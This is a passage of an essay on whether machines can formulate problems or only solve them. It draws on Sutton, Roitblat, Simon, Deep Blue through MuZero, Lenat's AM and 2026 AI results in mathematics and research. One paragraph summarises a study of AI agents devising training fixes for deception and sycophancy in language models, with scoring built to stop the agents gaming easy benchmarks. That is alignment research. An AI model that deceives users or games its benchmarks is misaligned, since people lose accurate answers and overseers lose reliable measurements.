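| Problem formulation | By method | Someone finds a representation that suits a new class of problems | Machines that can formulate problems as well as solve them | The people who structured the problems |
| Ideas, institutions and money | By projects, laboratories and funding | Difficulties of scale, broken promises, budget cuts | New abilities and useful applications | Founders, laboratories and funders |
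| Rivalry between symbols and neurons | By which side dominates | A change in evidence, allies, data or computing power | Each side has its own standard | The winning side, until historians revise the story |
| Computation | By when general methods overtake hand-built ones | Computation becomes cheap enough | Performance that keeps rising with computation | General methods and cheaper hardware |

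Many of these explanations are compatible. A new representation can make a method possible, funding can determine who develops it, and cheaper hardware can determine when it becomes useful. The writers also choose different turning points because they are looking for different things. Roitblat says that by the end of the 1960s most researchers had turned from general intelligence to specific problems, and then to specific problems with economic value. Nilsson's section "Scaling Back AI's Goals" comes about two decades later in his chronology, after the second winter.

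In *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, Chauvet (2018) proposes a regular pattern in which early success leads to philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulty. He dates the criticism to 1958, 1988 and 2018. These dates fit the history poorly, since the Hubert Dreyfus essay he uses for the first round came out in 1965, and no stagnation followed 2018.

Sutton and Roitblat agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Neither believes that building human expertise into a machine will produce general intelligence. Sutton wants agents that "can discover like we can", and Roitblat similarly calls for machines that create their own representations. Roitblat also accepts that chess programs needed more computing power to succeed.

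Roitblat and Sutton disagree about whether human contributions are essential or a temporary convenience. Part of this disagreement disappears if we separate knowing how to solve a problem from formulating it. In speech recognition, people decided that the input would be a recording and the output a transcript, and they supplied examples of both. Researchers later discarded expert knowledge about how to get from one to the other. Sutton's cases show that machines can often do without such expertise, but not that they can do without people to define the task.

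The remaining disagreement is about what more computation can do. Sutton would have designers build in only "meta-methods", general procedures that find the structure of a problem for themselves. Roitblat says that nobody knows a method for finding a new representation, so more computation only helps a machine search within the representation it already has. On Sutton's view, people should need to contribute less as computation grows, while on Roitblat's, each new class of problems will need another human insight, however fast the hardware.

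### The moving goalposts

McCorduck complains that critics change the standard whenever AI meets it. Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016) quotes her remark that each time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said, "That's not thinking". The reaction to Deep Blue's 1997 match fits her description. According to American Heritage, once the excitement had passed, most people thought the match showed only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations.

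McCorduck judges whether a system thinks by what it does. In a question-and-answer passage about her book, she says that making difficult judgments, choosing among plausible alternatives and acting on the choice count as thinking, even if programs mostly don't do these things the way people do. She also suspects a social motive behind resistance to the idea of thinking machines, because the intellectuals who objected took much of their identity from their intelligence. Nilsson similarly defines intelligence broadly, as whatever enables something to function "appropriately and with foresight in its environment", and places people, animals and some machines along a continuum.

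Roitblat answered McCorduck's complaint in 2025, writing that what looks like moving the goalposts is a "tacit recognition" that solving a problem doesn't prove the solver used general intelligence. He has a good point about chess. Hofstadter and others had expected a winning program to need general intelligence, and after programs won with tree search instead, it was reasonable to stop using chess as the test.

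However, McCorduck and Roitblat are partly talking about different things. McCorduck defends the claim that machines think, while Roitblat denies that they have general intelligence. A checkers program could think without having general intelligence. In her 2019 memoir, McCorduck mentions a finding that champion programs falter when the task changes even slightly, which is the kind of narrowness Roitblat has in mind.

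Roitblat's reply is a weaker defence of critics who leave it unclear what success would change their minds, as he does with language models. He does call for experiments to test whether a competence is general. These would answer McCorduck's complaint if both sides agreed beforehand which results would count as evidence of generality.

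## Have machines chosen the representation or the problem?

Roitblat claims that people structure problems and machines merely solve them, which assumes that we can tell structuring from solving. He takes the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems from Herbert Simon, but the paper he cites for it argues that there is no real boundary between the two kinds of problem.

### Simon's architect

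Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists six conditions for a well-structured problem. Three of them make up Roitblat's definition, and the others are harder to meet. The space of states must be able to represent any knowledge the solver might acquire. If the problem involves acting on the world, the space must also reflect the laws of nature exactly. Finally, using the space must take only a practical amount of computation.

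Simon thought that even chess is not a fully well-structured problem. Every position has a best move in principle, but no machine can compute it, so a program picks the move with the highest estimated value and learns from the opponent's reply whether the estimate was any good. Choosing one move is a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game means redefining the problem repeatedly. Proving theorems is not fully well structured either. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal, but a mathematician can also borrow the plan of a proof from a similar theorem, or reason about the logic from outside it. Simon wrote that ingenuity, "whatever it is", generally requires going beyond the original problem space.

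His main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client mentions a budget and a number of rooms, but nobody could list in advance every material worth considering (Simon's list includes ice and camel's hides). The architect divides the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, then divides the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. For the heating, the architect recalls or looks up the indoor temperature to maintain, the coldest weather to expect and the rate at which the walls lose heat. Designing the heating is then a well-structured problem. The solutions for different parts may conflict, so the architect has to go back and reconcile them.

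Simon proposed that a program could work the same way without a new kind of process. It would combine something like the General Problem Solver with a mechanism that detects features of the half-finished design and retrieves relevant knowledge.

Simon partly supports Roitblat. He says it is hardly an exaggeration that the only well-structured problems are ill-structured ones that somebody has formalized for a solver, and he grants that much of the effort goes into structuring. But he denies that structuring is the whole job, because if it were, a person given a series of similar problems would find only the first one difficult. His real disagreement with Roitblat is about whether machines can do the structuring with methods they already have.

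Simon's architect was only a sketch of a program, and he acknowledged that AI systems still lacked the large memory it required. Retrieval also explains how someone assembles a house from known parts better than it explains how someone first thinks of a new kind of structure. But if Simon is right about the boundary, asking which parts of the structure a particular system supplied for itself is more useful than sorting problems into two types.

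### Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero

Chess allows a fairly clean comparison because the game stayed the same while the programs changed. Deep Blue's designers built in the rules and an evaluation function that recognized about 8,000 features of a position. They set most of the weights by hand, and grandmasters helped them prepare a book of opening moves.

DeepMind's AlphaZero received the rules but no openings, human games or piece values. It played millions of games against itself and trained a network to estimate who would win from a position and which moves were worth considering. Its designers encoded the board as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, one for each type of piece on each side and others for information such as castling rights.

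DeepMind's next program, MuZero, looks ahead without using the rules of the game. One part of its network turns the board into an array of numbers called a hidden state. Another part predicts the hidden state that will follow a given move, and a third estimates from any hidden state who will win and which moves to try. Training adjusts all the parts together to improve these predictions, and the hidden state doesn't have to resemble a chessboard. MuZero played chess as well as AlphaZero, and the same method learned to play 57 Atari games.

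| | Deep Blue (1997) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game and what counts as winning | People | People | People |
| Encoding of the board as input | People | People | People |
| Search method | People | People | People |
| Network design | No network | People | People |
| Evaluation of positions | People, with some automatic tuning | Learned | Learned |
| States and effects of moves within the search | People | People | Learned |

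Designers of game-playing programs clearly supply less than they used to. They first stopped supplying knowledge of how to play well, as Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" would lead one to expect. Roitblat denies that deep networks learn their own representations, but if a representation defines what counts as a state and what a move does, then MuZero learned the one it searches. Its designers fixed the size of the hidden state but did not decide what the numbers in it stand for.

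People still supplied a good deal. During training, an ordinary simulator applied the real rules, listed the legal moves in the current position and determined the winner. All three programs also search a tree, an idea that Roitblat traces to de Groot or Shannon. The comparison counts against his claim about representations but doesn't affect his claim about problem formulation.

### A program that proposed its own concepts

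In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, completed AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts without being given a game to win or a theorem to prove. It started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for modifying concepts and judging which were interesting. For instance, if a concept had very few examples, AM might loosen its definition. It arrived at numbers and multiplication, and also at primes, which nobody had asked it to look at. It conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes.

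Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained the program's success in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by altering these programs. For example, under one Lisp definition, two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Deleting the condition about first items leaves a definition that compares only the lengths of the lists, which is close to the idea of number. Lisp suits mathematics so well that small, random-looking changes to short definitions often produce something meaningful. As AM's concepts became more complicated, their definitions grew longer, fewer changes produced anything meaningful, and the discoveries gradually stopped.

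AM is strong evidence for Roitblat because, although the program proposed concepts, people had chosen a notation in which good concepts lay close together. But he overstated his case when he told TechTalks that we have no method for generating representations and goals. AM had one, which worked for a while in one small area of mathematics.

### Open problems in mathematics

Roitblat wrote in 2025 that current models could not solve insight problems "for which there is no known answer". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four machine checks of the roughly 17 million lines, one of them using independently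 written software, finished without errors.

A person, Bernhard Riemann, posed the problem in 1859, when he proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof, so there was no doubt about what would count as success or whether it was worth having.

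Alpöge and Claude both contributed new ideas. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler, related problem involving polynomials instead of whole numbers. His method constructs a function that vanishes many times over at each point being counted, which limits how many such points there can be. Repeated vanishing depends on derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge steered the work toward a setting that resembled a toy version he and Claude had already explored. There they found a substitute in chains of "theta lifts", operations from another part of number theory that each imitate some of the repeated vanishing. Claude proposed the chain's length. By Alpöge's account, Claude far outpaced him near the end, in mathematics he had not mastered.

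Finding a substitute for repeated vanishing looks very much like finding a new representation. But in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search. He reasons that the axioms already imply every theorem, and that proving one therefore means finding a route through an enormous tree of logical steps. He adds that mathematicians studying the proof have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in it. If Zador is right, Roitblat could call the Riemann hypothesis a path problem and keep his claim about insight.

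That defence is too broad, because it would turn every provable conjecture, including the mutilated checkerboard, into a path problem and leave hardly any mathematical insight for people either. Simon's remarks on theorem proving also apply here. The tree exists in principle, but a solver can get through it in reasonable time only by bringing in knowledge from elsewhere. Zador's own map of five computer-checked proofs suggests that this happened on a large scale. The Riemann proof draws on 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 percent of the links between its steps cross from one field to another. Zador isn't a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically by file name, so the figures are rough.

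Roitblat's prediction therefore looks wrong for a mathematician working with a model, but it is harder to say how wrong it is for a model alone. Mathematicians are still trying to understand the proof, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces its central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove outright. A clearer account of the proof might give more of the credit to either the mathematician or the model.

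People and machines divided the work differently in other results from 2026. A colleague at the University of Chicago suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, and Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove it. People also supplied the question for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach the AI used.

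Some months before the proof, Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it raised a known lower bound in a related question about the zeros of Riemann's zeta function from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic called the result an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Switching from an intractable problem to a tractable related one is part of formulating a problem, but mathematicians had already posed the related question too.

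### Choosing what to work on

We learn little from famous conjectures about whether a machine can find a worthwhile problem, because people have already found those problems. Ordinary research is a better test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, including planning research projects. In October the leading models averaged 65 percent on the group's grading scheme.

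*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the next round, which included newer models. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Roitblat would predict roughly these weaknesses. But the averages also cover jobs such as graphic design, so they don't measure problem formulation by itself, and a model that falls short of a professional standard may still have the ability.

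In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied a task in which people had fixed the goal. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and picked several benchmarks for each. Teams of AI agents then proposed training methods, tested them on small models and used the scores to decide what to try next. A method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark, which kept the agents from concentrating on the easiest.

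Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest was uneven because the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. It is more telling that agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

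Roitblat's 2025 list of human contributions includes the training data, the training regimen and the method of adjusting parameters. In this experiment machines chose much of this for other machines, so these items are no longer only human contributions. The agents did stay close to the published literature, and 98 percent of their methods for correcting the tendency to cave in to users built on the same kind of intervention. People also chose the failures and the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues concede that without benchmarks the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". A person or a machine would have to notice an unknown failure before the agents could work on it.

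ARC-AGI-3 tests a step between solving a problem and posing one. Players get small games without instructions and have to discover the goal as well as reach it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one.

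The difference of almost 30 points shows how much the surrounding software can matter. Whether that help counts as anthropogenic debt depends on what the software does. A place to keep notes is like pencil and paper, whereas a program that picks out the objects on the screen would supply part of the representation. The standard score suggests that the model can often work out an unstated goal without the adapted setup. But the games' designers had already chosen the goal, and finding it is easier than deciding what it should be.

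### What a success reveals about the method

Roitblat argues in general against reading too much into results like these. He says we commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent when we infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it solved it, just as we can't tell who took cookies from the fact that they are missing. A general intelligence would pass the test, but a system that passes may have done so in some other way.

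He illustrates this with the original ARC-AGI test, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. He suggests that developers could generate all the possible patterns and pay people to label them with the rules they might illustrate. The model's answers would then come from human reasoning. This can't work as he describes it, because even a 3-by-3 grid in ten colours has a billion possible patterns, and the test allows grids of 30 by 30. Developers could, however, write programs that generate large numbers of practice puzzles from likely rules, so his concern still applies.

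The logical point is correct, but it only rules out certainty. Investigators routinely infer causes from effects by looking for results that rival explanations make unlikely. Nobody had a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof rules out the explanation that the model had memorized one. The model may still have recombined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too. Roitblat also told TechTalks that people don't always solve problems the way they say or think they do, which means the evidence for human insight has a similar gap.

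Experiments that change one thing at a time can narrow the gap. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system to see what its success depended on. On one behaviour, the agents closed 29.4 percent of the distance to a perfect score with a survey of the literature and 20.7 percent without it. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once, so the numbers are only suggestive, but repeated runs could show how much a result depends on material people had written.

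Testers could check whether a model can find a new representation by giving it new puzzles like the checkerboard one, where direct search is hopeless but a different description makes the answer easy. They would write the puzzles after the model's training had ended, give no hint of the useful description, and then enlarge the board. A model that was still searching should fail as the board grew, while one that had found the description should keep succeeding. If models reliably passed, and the surrounding software hadn't supplied the description, that would be strong evidence against Roitblat's claim about insight.

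The closest thing to such a test so far favours Roitblat. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results based on a single technique, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

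Problem formulation would take longer to test. Evaluators could give models and researchers the same broad field, with no benchmark, and have specialists judge the proposed problems without knowing who proposed them. The specialists might at first overlook a good problem that looks unpromising or favor a fashionable one that leads nowhere, so someone would have to work on the problems for several years to see which were worth the effort.
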